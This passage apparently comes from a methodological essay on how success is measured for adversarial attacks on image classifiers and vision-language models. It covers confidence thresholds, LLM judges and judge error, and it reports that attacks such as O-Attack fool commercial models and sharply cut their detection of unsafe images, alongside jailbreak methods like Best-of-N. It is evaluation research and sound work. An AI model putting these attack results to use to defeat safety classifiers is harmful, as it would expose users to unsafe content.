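| Original CIFAR-10 | Network in Network | 35.20% | 60.08% |
| Original CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 31.40% | 53.58% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 16.04% | 22.91% |

The average confidence of successful attacks is clearly below 50 percent only on ImageNet. By Markov's inequality, at most 46 percent of those successes could reach the 50 percent cut-off, so a filter would lower the success rate from 16 percent to at most about 7 percent. The original CIFAR-10 averages are so close to 50 percent that it is hard to tell from them how many images a filter would drop. On the Kaggle images, AllConv's average of 79.40 percent means that at least 59 percent of the successful attacks had confidence above 50 percent.

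Part of the difference comes from the goals set for the two searches. On the Kaggle images, the attack raised the confidence of a chosen target class until it passed 50 percent. On ImageNet, it lowered the confidence of the correct class until it fell below 5 percent. The ImageNet search did not reward confident wrong answers, which Su and colleagues give as the reason for the low average. They expect a different scoring function to give different results. A 50 percent filter would therefore measure the ImageNet attack against a goal it was not designed to meet.

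In one of Su and colleagues' ImageNet successes, the top class had a confidence of only 5.53 percent. They describe the classifier's output as almost uniform, which goes too far, because an even split over 1,000 classes would give each one 0.1 percent. But at least 18 other classes must have shared the remaining confidence, since none had more than the top class. A confidence cut-off above 5.53 percent would count this attack as a failure, even though it stopped the classifier from recognising the picture by changing one pixel out of about 51,500.

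The ImageNet test used only 150 images, so its 16 percent success rate (95 percent Wilson interval: 11 to 23 percent) represents about 24 successes. Discarding the low-confidence ones would leave about ten at most, too few to learn much about which images are vulnerable.

### Which successes a filter removes

A confidence cut-off understates vulnerability most when the classifier has many classes, especially if several resemble the target. Suppose an attacker wants a goose to be classified as a mongoose, and the classifier gives mongoose 40 percent, meerkat 25, weasel 25 and everything else 10. The image fails a 50 percent cut-off even though 90 percent of the confidence is on three similar animals. If the classifier treated those animals as one class, the same image would pass.

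In the extreme case, if the list of classes contained an exact duplicate of the target, the two copies would always have equal logits. Neither could exceed 50 percent confidence, so every attack on that target would score zero under the filter. Real classes are never exact duplicates, but ImageNet has many near-duplicates. The number of classes doesn't determine confidence by itself either. When no minimum confidence was required, average confidence was higher on GTSRB, which has 43 classes, than on EuroSAT, which has ten.

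The images that pass a confidence filter are therefore not a representative sample of the successes. In a hypothetical test with 100 successes, 50 have target classes with close relatives among the other classes, and 50 have isolated target classes. If 10 images in the first group and 45 in the second exceed 50 percent confidence, isolated targets make up 82 percent of the images that pass, up from 50 percent before filtering. An evaluator who looked only at those images would conclude that isolated classes are easier targets, even though the attack succeeded equally often on both groups.

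Discarding successes that only just crossed the boundary may well also increase the average perturbation in a mixed set of images, making the classifier look more robust than it is. A 50 percent confidence filter would remove DeepFool's goose photograph, one of the best demonstrations of how small a change can be. Such images are also worth keeping because, as Su and colleagues note, adversarial images near a decision boundary can help researchers describe its shape.

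### When the filter reverses a ranking

In a hypothetical comparison, attacks P and Q each try to make a classifier predict a target class on the same 100 images. P makes the target the top prediction on 90 images, but the classifier's confidence in it exceeds 50 percent on only 30 of them. Q makes the target the top prediction on 60 images, with confidence above 50 percent on 55 of them.

| Measure | Attack P | Attack Q | Higher |
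|---|---|---|---|
| Target ranks first | 90 of 100 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | P |
| Target above 50%, all attacks in the denominator | 30 of 100 (30%) | 55 of 100 (55%) | Q |
| Target above 50%, dropped images removed from the denominator too | 30 of 40 (75%) | 55 of 95 (58%) | P |

The filter drops 60 of P's successes and five of Q's, which puts Q ahead. Neither order is likely to be due to chance. Without the filter, the Wilson intervals are 83 to 94 percent for P and 50 to 69 percent for Q. With it, they are 22 to 40 percent for P and 45 to 64 percent for Q. Testing more images would only make both orders more certain, because the two success rates measure different things. Plotting each attack's success rate against the confidence threshold would show the curves crossing at a threshold somewhere below 50 percent.

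The last row shows a mistake that an evaluator could make without noticing. If the evaluator discards an image by deleting its entry from the results file, the image also leaves the denominator. P then has only its 30 confident successes and 10 outright failures, so its score rises to 75 percent and it leads again. Counting the deleted successes as failures would have given P a lower score.

P may have scored lower with the filter only because it stopped as soon as the target ranked first, while Q kept going. If the evaluator reran P and let it stop only at 50 percent confidence, many of its 60 weak successes might pass the filter after a slightly larger change, as happened with Enhanced Targeted DeepFool on ImageNet. The evaluator could then fairly compare the two attacks' success rates at the same cut-off and perturbation budget.

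A milder case appears in the one-pixel experiments, where Su and colleagues compared their evolutionary search with one that tries random pixels and colours. On AllConv, the random search fooled the network on 49.70 percent of the Kaggle images and the evolutionary search on 68.71 percent, but the random search had the higher average confidence, at 87.73 percent compared with 79.40. Ranking the two by confidence would therefore favour the search that fails more often. The scoring may partly explain the difference in confidence, since they recorded the highest confidence from 100 random attempts on each image, whereas the evolutionary search stopped soon after passing 50 percent. On VGG16, the evolutionary search was ahead on both measures.

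### The statistical cost of a yes-or-no measure

Medical statisticians have studied the same problem for decades. A clinical trial may record how much each patient improved but count only those who passed some threshold, called responders. In *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, Snapinn and Jiang (2007) calculated how many more patients a trial needs when it discards the exact measurements.

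They assumed that the results in both groups follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution with the same spread. The averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations, and the trial should have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the averages takes 526 patients in each group. Comparing the numbers of responders takes more, depending on the threshold:

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the midpoint between the groups | Patients per group | Multiple of 526 | Share of the information kept |
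|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 827 | 1.6 | 64% |
| 1 | 1,204 | 2.3 | 44% |
| 2 | 4,053 | 7.7 | 13% |

The last column is 526 divided by the number of patients required. For small differences between the groups, it is close to

$$\frac{\varphi(x)^2}{\Phi(x)\,\big(1-\Phi(x)\big)}$$

where $x$ is the threshold, $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve at that point and $\Phi$ is the area to its left. The value is greatest in the middle and falls quickly towards either end. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, put the loss for a split at the median in a more memorable way, comparing it to discarding a third of the data. That agrees with the first row, where 36 percent of the information is lost.

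For attacks, a cut-off is therefore least informative when nearly all the images pass it or nearly all fail. If two attacks produce typical confidences of 20 and 25 percent, counting the images above 90 percent distinguishes them poorly. The exact multiples from trials don't carry over to attacks, because confidences tend not to follow a bell curve, though leads in logits may come closer. Two attacks also usually share the same source images, while each patient in a trial belongs to only one group.

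Altman and Royston also object that a split treats cases just on either side of it as very different. Snapinn and Jiang give the example of two dieters who lost 4.9 and 5.1 percent of their weight. A trial with a 5 percent threshold puts them in different groups, and puts the second dieter in the same group as someone who lost 20 percent. Similarly, a 50 percent confidence cut-off separates an image at 49 percent from one at 51 percent, and groups the second with one at 99 percent.

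The ordinary success rate also discards information, since it records whether an image gets the wrong label but not by how much. Its threshold is justified, however, by Snapinn and Jiang's exception for useful thresholds. They accept a threshold when crossing it has a consequence, such as when a test result decides whether a patient has an operation. A classifier's decision boundary qualifies because the label changes there. Nothing changes at 50 percent confidence unless the system around the classifier has a rule that depends on it.

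A strict threshold also does not show that an effect is large. Snapinn and Jiang point out that a trial with enough patients can find even a tiny difference in responders statistically significant. Likewise, an attack that makes the target 99 percent confident on 2 percent of images may be reliably better than one that does so on 1 percent, but still fail on nearly all images.

A yes-or-no measure sometimes works better than the full scale. *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation*, a study of a scale for rating how well patients respond to lithium, used simulated data in which ratings were less reliable at one end of the scale than at the other. Splitting the scale near one end then gave more statistical power than using the full scores. Whether this applies to confidence depends on the test. A fixed classifier returns practically the same confidences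 every time it processes the same file, so low values are no noisier than high ones. With photographs of a printed patch, confidences can vary because lighting and angle do. If repeated photographs showed that low confidences fluctuate much more than high ones, a cut-off could be justified despite the information it discards.

Researchers can also use exact measurements to estimate the share of cases that pass a threshold. *Improving the power of clinical trials of rheumatoid arthritis* recommends using the continuous data to estimate response rates, because a plain count ignores how far each patient was above or below the threshold. An evaluator could similarly fit a distribution to the target's confidences and calculate the share above 50 percent. This estimate would vary less from sample to sample than a direct count, but it would be wrong if the fitted distribution had the wrong shape.

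### How to discard images openly

A confidence cut-off is the right choice when the system itself ignores low-confidence answers, as the photo service described earlier does. It may also be necessary for comparison with earlier work that reported only rates filtered at the same cut-off. The evaluator can then report both the filtered and unfiltered rates.

The evaluator should fix the cut-off before seeing the results. In the comparison of P and Q, an evaluator who chose it afterwards could make either attack win. Altman and Royston warn that picking the cut-off with the most convincing result exaggerates the difference between groups and often produces a false positive. If an evaluator compared two equally good attacks at five cut-offs, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 23 percent if the tests were independent. Tests on the same images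 are not independent, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 5 percent. The guideline *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* notes that a split at a percentile chosen in advance introduces no bias.

A cut-off fixed in advance can still be a bad one. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*, on Alzheimer's trials, argues that a single threshold is unlikely to suit every patient in every setting. A single confidence cut-off is just as unlikely to suit every classifier, given how much their calibration differs. The evaluator should say whether the cut-off represents a rule in a real system or is just a convention.

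Dropped images should stay in the denominator as failures under the stated rule, and the report should also give their number. For attack P, it could state that the target ranked first on 90 of 100 images and exceeded 50 percent on 30 of those. Readers could then work out that the filter removed 60 successes, which they couldn't learn from "30 percent" alone. If two denominators are reasonable, reporting the rate for each takes one extra line. *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, which uses DeepFool against classifiers that detect attacks on networked devices, reports both the fooling rate and the success rate among correctly classified samples, though it calls both of them attack success rates.

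If there is no room for a success-threshold curve, grouping the successes into bands is an easy improvement on a single cut-off. Altman and Royston say that using four or five groups instead of two can lose quite little information. If the evaluator split P's 60 weak successes at 25 percent, readers could see whether most of them were just below the cut-off or far below it.

An evaluator who controls the attack can often do better by rerunning it with the cut-off as a stopping rule. On ImageNet, Enhanced Targeted DeepFool needed only 8 percent more perturbation to meet a minimum confidence of 50 percent. After such a rerun, the count no longer depends on where the first run stopped, and an image that still falls short within the budget is a real failure to produce a confident error.

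## Counting success when the model answers in words

An image classifier assigns a confidence to every class on a fixed list, so an evaluator can check where the target class ranks. A vision-language model answers in ordinary language. For a photograph of geese, it might write "ducks near a dock" or "birds on a lake", and the evaluator has to decide whether either answer counts as "goose".

Models that answer in words use softmax to assign probabilities to the next fragment of text, not to what the picture shows. The probability of "goose" depends on the words before it, and the model can express the same idea in many other ways. To measure the model's confidence that the picture shows a goose, an evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of every answer with that meaning. Commercial services often don't reveal these probabilities, so researchers usually score the finished answer.

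### Comparing two descriptions

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested O-Attack, which alters a source photograph so that models describe it as if it were a different photograph, the target. They used 1,000 source images and 1,000 target images, and let each pixel value change by up to 16 steps out of 255. The model under attack describes the altered image and, separately, the target image. Another language model, called the judge, reads both descriptions and returns a similarity score from 0 to 1. If $s_i$ is the score for pair $i$, the success rate at threshold $\tau$ and the mean similarity are

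$$\text{ASR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[s_i > \tau], \qquad \bar{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i$$

The main results use a threshold of 0.5. The judge's instructions define the scale roughly as follows:

| Score | Relation between the two descriptions |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Almost the same meaning |
| 0.8–0.9 | Same subject, closely related descriptions |
| 0.7–0.8 | Same subject and core meaning, some details differ |
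| 0.5–0.7 | Same subject, but another perspective or missing details |
| 0.3–0.5 | Same general theme, different descriptions |
| 0.0–0.2 | Different subjects |

On this scale, two descriptions begin to share a subject at roughly 0.5. A score of exactly 0.5 belongs to two bands, and the rule excludes it. If the judge tends to return round numbers, accepting "at least 0.5" instead of "above 0.5" could change the result for many images. Rewriting the bands could also change the success rate, even if the descriptions stayed the same.

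### What a score above 0.5 leaves open

Similarity scores, unlike softmax confidences, don't have to add up to 1, so a score above 0.5 doesn't show that the target ranks first. Suppose the source shows a goose, the target shows a mongoose, and the model describes the altered image as "a mongoose standing beside a goose". The judge could score this description 0.7 against the target's description and 0.7 against the source's. The attack would count as a success even though the model still recognises the goose. An evaluator could check the ranking by scoring both comparisons and requiring the target's score to be higher.

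Some descriptions mix elements of the source and target images. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, the source is a motorboat and the target is sheep in a field. One model described sheep looking out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. Another mentioned sheep but called the scene surreal and digitally manipulated. The judge is instructed not to lower the score much for extra information unless it contradicts the other description, so answers like these may well pass. Both answers satisfy an attacker who only wants the model to mention sheep, although the second also warns the user that the picture looks manipulated.

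Some pairs might pass because the two photographs were already alike. An evaluator can measure this by comparing the descriptions of the unaltered images. The weakest attack in Nie and colleagues' tests gives a rough substitute for this comparison. It succeeded on 0.6 percent of pairs on average across ten commercial models, with a mean similarity of 0.025, so chance resemblance probably explains very little of the higher rates. The choice of pairs may still matter slightly. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) found that the source and target were a little more alike in successful attacks than in failed ones on all 12 models tested, though this doesn't show that the resemblance caused the successes.

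The model may also misdescribe the target photograph, so that the judge compares the altered image with the wrong description. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), which introduced MPCAttack, recommends using reference descriptions instead when a dataset provides them. A service may give different answers to the same image after an update or under different settings, so Nie and colleagues advise keeping the raw responses.

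### Two measures that can disagree

The next table compares O-Attack with M-Attack, an earlier method from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025). Nie and colleagues ran both and scored them with the same 0.5 threshold.

| Model | O-Attack success | O-Attack mean similarity | M-Attack success | M-Attack mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 77.2% | 0.650 | 29.1% | 0.325 |
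| Claude 4.6 | 81.6% | 0.693 | 42.8% | 0.452 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 80.9% | 0.678 | 38.2% | 0.419 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85.7% | 0.700 | 37.6% | 0.469 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 83.2% | 0.668 | 40.9% | 0.439 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.7% | 0.652 | 49.5% | 0.504 |
| MiniMax M3 | 64.6% | 0.580 | 23.9% | 0.314 |
| GLM-4.6V | 84.7% | 0.688 | 52.2% | 0.529 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 62.3% | 0.571 | 31.1% | 0.358 |
| Step 3.7 | 70.6% | 0.607 | 17.0% | 0.256 |
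| Average | 77.1% | 0.648 | 36.2% | 0.407 |

In the paper's list of model identifiers, "Claude 4.6" is Claude Sonnet 4.6 and "Gemini 3.1" is the Flash-Lite version. The list has Grok 4.1 where the results have Grok 4.3.

M-Attack succeeds more often on Claude 4.6 than on Grok 4.3 (42.8 percent compared with 37.6), but its mean similarity is lower on Claude (0.452 compared with 0.469). Likewise, of the two invented attacks compared earlier, the one with more images above 50 percent confidence had the lower mean confidence.

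The mean similarity is the area under the curve of success rate against threshold. M-Attack's curve for Claude is higher than its curve for Grok at a threshold of 0.5 but has less area under it, so the Grok curve must be higher at some other thresholds. The two published numbers don't show which.

The choice of measure can also change which attack looks better on a single model. With a smaller budget of 12 steps out of 255, MPCAttack succeeded on 75 percent of images against Qwen 3.5 and O-Attack on 71 percent. But O-Attack had the higher mean similarity (0.636 versus 0.619). The success rates at this budget are all whole percentages, which would fit a test of 100 images, so the gap may be only four images.

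In an appendix, Nie and colleagues vary the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 for O-Attack and one competitor, FOA-Attack, on 19 models. Both attacks' success rates fall as the threshold rises, and many approach zero at the strictest thresholds, but O-Attack stays ahead over most of the range. This is good evidence that its lead over FOA-Attack doesn't depend on choosing 0.5. But FOA-Attack was fairly easy to beat. It averaged 44.0 percent success on the ten commercial models, compared with 65.5 percent for the runner-up, M-Attack-V2. They don't test whether O-Attack's smaller lead over M-Attack-V2 would hold at other thresholds.

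### Thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9

Earlier work used different thresholds. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* counted scores above 0.3 as successes. Two months later, *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), which introduced FOA-Attack, raised the threshold to 0.5, arguing that a higher score means the two images have the same subject. The field hasn't settled on 0.5, and *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) went back to 0.3, counting a score of exactly 0.3 as a success.

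In O-Attack's instructions, a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means the descriptions share only a general theme. M-Attack's original 95 percent success rate on GPT-4o therefore came from a more lenient rule than the 36.2 percent average in the table above. The tests also used different models, so the threshold can't explain the whole difference.

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results for its own attack at a very high threshold of 0.9. Against Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, the attack passed that threshold on 15.0 percent of pairs, with a mean similarity of 0.614. Against GPT-5.4 with reasoning, it passed on 3.3 percent, with a mean of 0.416. A reader who saw only the 3.3 percent might think the attack had almost no effect on GPT-5.4's descriptions.

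Researchers can also check the description for keywords. For M-Attack, they wrote several keywords for each target image, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and had GPT-4o decide which ones the description matched. They checked a fifth of the results by hand. On 100 images, the attack on GPT-4o gave these rates:

| Rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.3 | 95% |
| At least one keyword matched | 82% |
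| More than half matched | 54% |
| All matched | 13% |

At least 13 images must have passed the similarity rule without matching a single keyword. Keywords make it easier to see what the model got right, but the result depends on which keywords people choose and how strictly the matcher treats synonyms. In one O-Attack example with geese as the target, some models wrote "geese" and others "ducks". A high keyword rate shows only that the model's description covers more of the target. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* interprets it as a sign that the model is more confident, but a model can give a detailed description while being unsure of it.

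### Questions with a fixed set of answers

An evaluator can avoid similarity scores by asking a question that has only a few possible answers. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether images contained a particular kind of unsafe content. O-Attack reduced the share of unsafe images that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3 to 9.1 percent, and the share that Claude detected from 65.7 to 1.0 percent. These figures are averages over four kinds of unsafe content.

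When the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, the success rate again depends on the denominator. Nie and colleagues count every unsafe image that the model labels safe, which gives a success rate of about 91 percent on GPT-5.5. This includes images that the model would have missed without an attack. Dividing the drop in detection by the original detection rate gives about 88 percent.

The evaluator can also ask the model how confident it is. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VisualMontage*, did this with 12 models and 544 false claims. Their images are authentic and unaltered, so they aren't adversarial examples. The test instead arranges real pictures and accurate captions to suggest something untrue. But the same scoring would work for altered images. The model accepts or rejects the claim and states a confidence from 0 to 1. The high-confidence success rate is

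$$\text{HC-ASR} = \frac{\text{acceptances with a stated confidence of at least } 0.8}{\text{all attempts}}$$

The ordinary success rate has the same denominator as the high-confidence rate but counts every acceptance. If the model accepts the claim without giving a usable confidence, the answer counts only towards the ordinary rate.

Suppose a model accepts 60 of 100 false claims. It states a confidence of at least 0.8 for 40 of those 60, a lower one for 10, and none for the other 10. The ordinary rate is 60 percent and the high-confidence rate is 40 percent. If the evaluator deleted the 10 answers with no stated confidence, the high-confidence rate would rise to 40 out of 90, or 44 percent.

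Hu and colleagues asked about each claim five times, giving 2,720 responses per model. According to the published counts, every acceptance by 11 of the 12 models came with a usable confidence, so the rule about missing values made no difference for them. For the remaining model, the published count of acceptances with a confidence is 2,160, but its success rate implies only 2,106 acceptances in total, possibly because of a misprint.

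The table shows five of the models. The last column is the high-confidence rate divided by the ordinary one.

| Model | Success rate | High-confidence success rate | Share of successes with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 62.3% | 44.3% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 63.8% | 29.7% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 48.6% | 17.6% | 36% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 47.7% | 46.3% | 97% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.0% | 78.2% | 99% |

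Claude Haiku 5.5 and InternVL3.5-14B accepted nearly the same share of false claims, but InternVL looks more than twice as vulnerable when measured by the high-confidence rate. The results don't show whether Claude was actually less confident or just states lower confidence numbers than InternVL does.

### A confidence the model states

A stated confidence, unlike a softmax confidence, is text that the model writes. It can change with the wording of the question or between repeated answers, and it is not guaranteed to be consistent with the model's other answers. In separate conversations, a model could accept both a claim and its opposite, each with a confidence of 0.9.

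A language model can also accept a claim while stating a confidence of 0.3, which a two-class classifier could never give its predicted class. Hu and colleagues warn that stated confidence isn't a calibrated probability. Softmax confidence often isn't either, but an evaluator who has a classifier's logits can at least see how it was computed and rescale it. Hu and colleagues also plot the high-confidence rate for every threshold, so readers don't have to rely on the 0.8 threshold.

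A cut-off still makes sense if a system acts on it, as with the photo service described earlier. For example, an assistant might forward only claims that it accepts with a stated confidence of at least 0.8.

### When the judge is wrong

The similarity rule relies on the judge to read descriptions correctly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on text attacks, in which a prompt tries to make a language model produce harmful content. The judges had to decide whether the response was harmful, which is a different task from reading image descriptions, so their error rates may not apply here.

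The researchers ran five attacks on four models and used one judge to select responses that it scored above 0.5 for harmfulness. People then labelled 6,642 of these responses and rated 1,437, or 22 percent, as harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless responses the wrong way round, and in one place gives the total as 6,442.)

They then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. One judge correctly classified 45 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unmodified harmful requests and 58 percent of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. Another judge had a 48 to 64 percent chance of scoring a random harmful response above a random harmless one, depending on the attack used on Llama.

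These results probably make the judges look worse than they are in ordinary use. People labelled only responses that the first judge had already flagged, which left out most of the obvious refusals. The title's comparison with a coin flip therefore applies to responses that are hard to judge. The labels also can't show how many harmful responses the first judge missed.

The researchers corrected for false positives by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also rated as harmful. In one comparison, the correction moved the Best-of-N attack from the highest success rate to the lowest.

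Best-of-N tries many slightly altered versions of a prompt, up to 10,000 for each request in this study, and standard scoring counts a success if the judge flags at least one response. Even if the judge wrongly flags only one harmless response in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10 percent after 100 independent attempts and over 99.9 percent after 10,000. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. An image attack that made many versions and kept the one with the highest similarity score would have the same problem. O-Attack avoids it because Nie and colleagues query the tested models only after finishing the image.

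Multiplying by precision can only lower a success rate, since it ignores successes that the judge missed. If $R$ is the reported rate, $P$ the precision and $M$ the share of reported failures that were really successes, the true rate is

$$R\,P + (1-R)\,M$$

Suppose a judge marks 60 of 100 attacks as successful, and 48 of those really succeeded. Of the 40 it marks as failed, 8 really succeeded. The true success rate is 56 percent, but correcting only for false positives gives 48 percent.

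For image attacks, an evaluator could estimate both kinds of error by asking people to compare a random sample of the descriptions with the target photographs. The sample should include passes and failures from every attack, because the judge may be more accurate on one attack's descriptions than on another's. On the ten commercial models, O-Attack scores 77.1 percent and M-Attack-V2 scores 65.5 percent. If the judge's precision were 80 percent for O-Attack and 95 percent for M-Attack-V2, the corrected rates would be 61.7 and 62.2 percent, putting M-Attack-V2 slightly ahead. There is no evidence that the precisions differ this much, but the published scores can't rule it out. Adding more judges is a weak substitute for human checks, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which nearly all the judges agreed but were consistently wrong.
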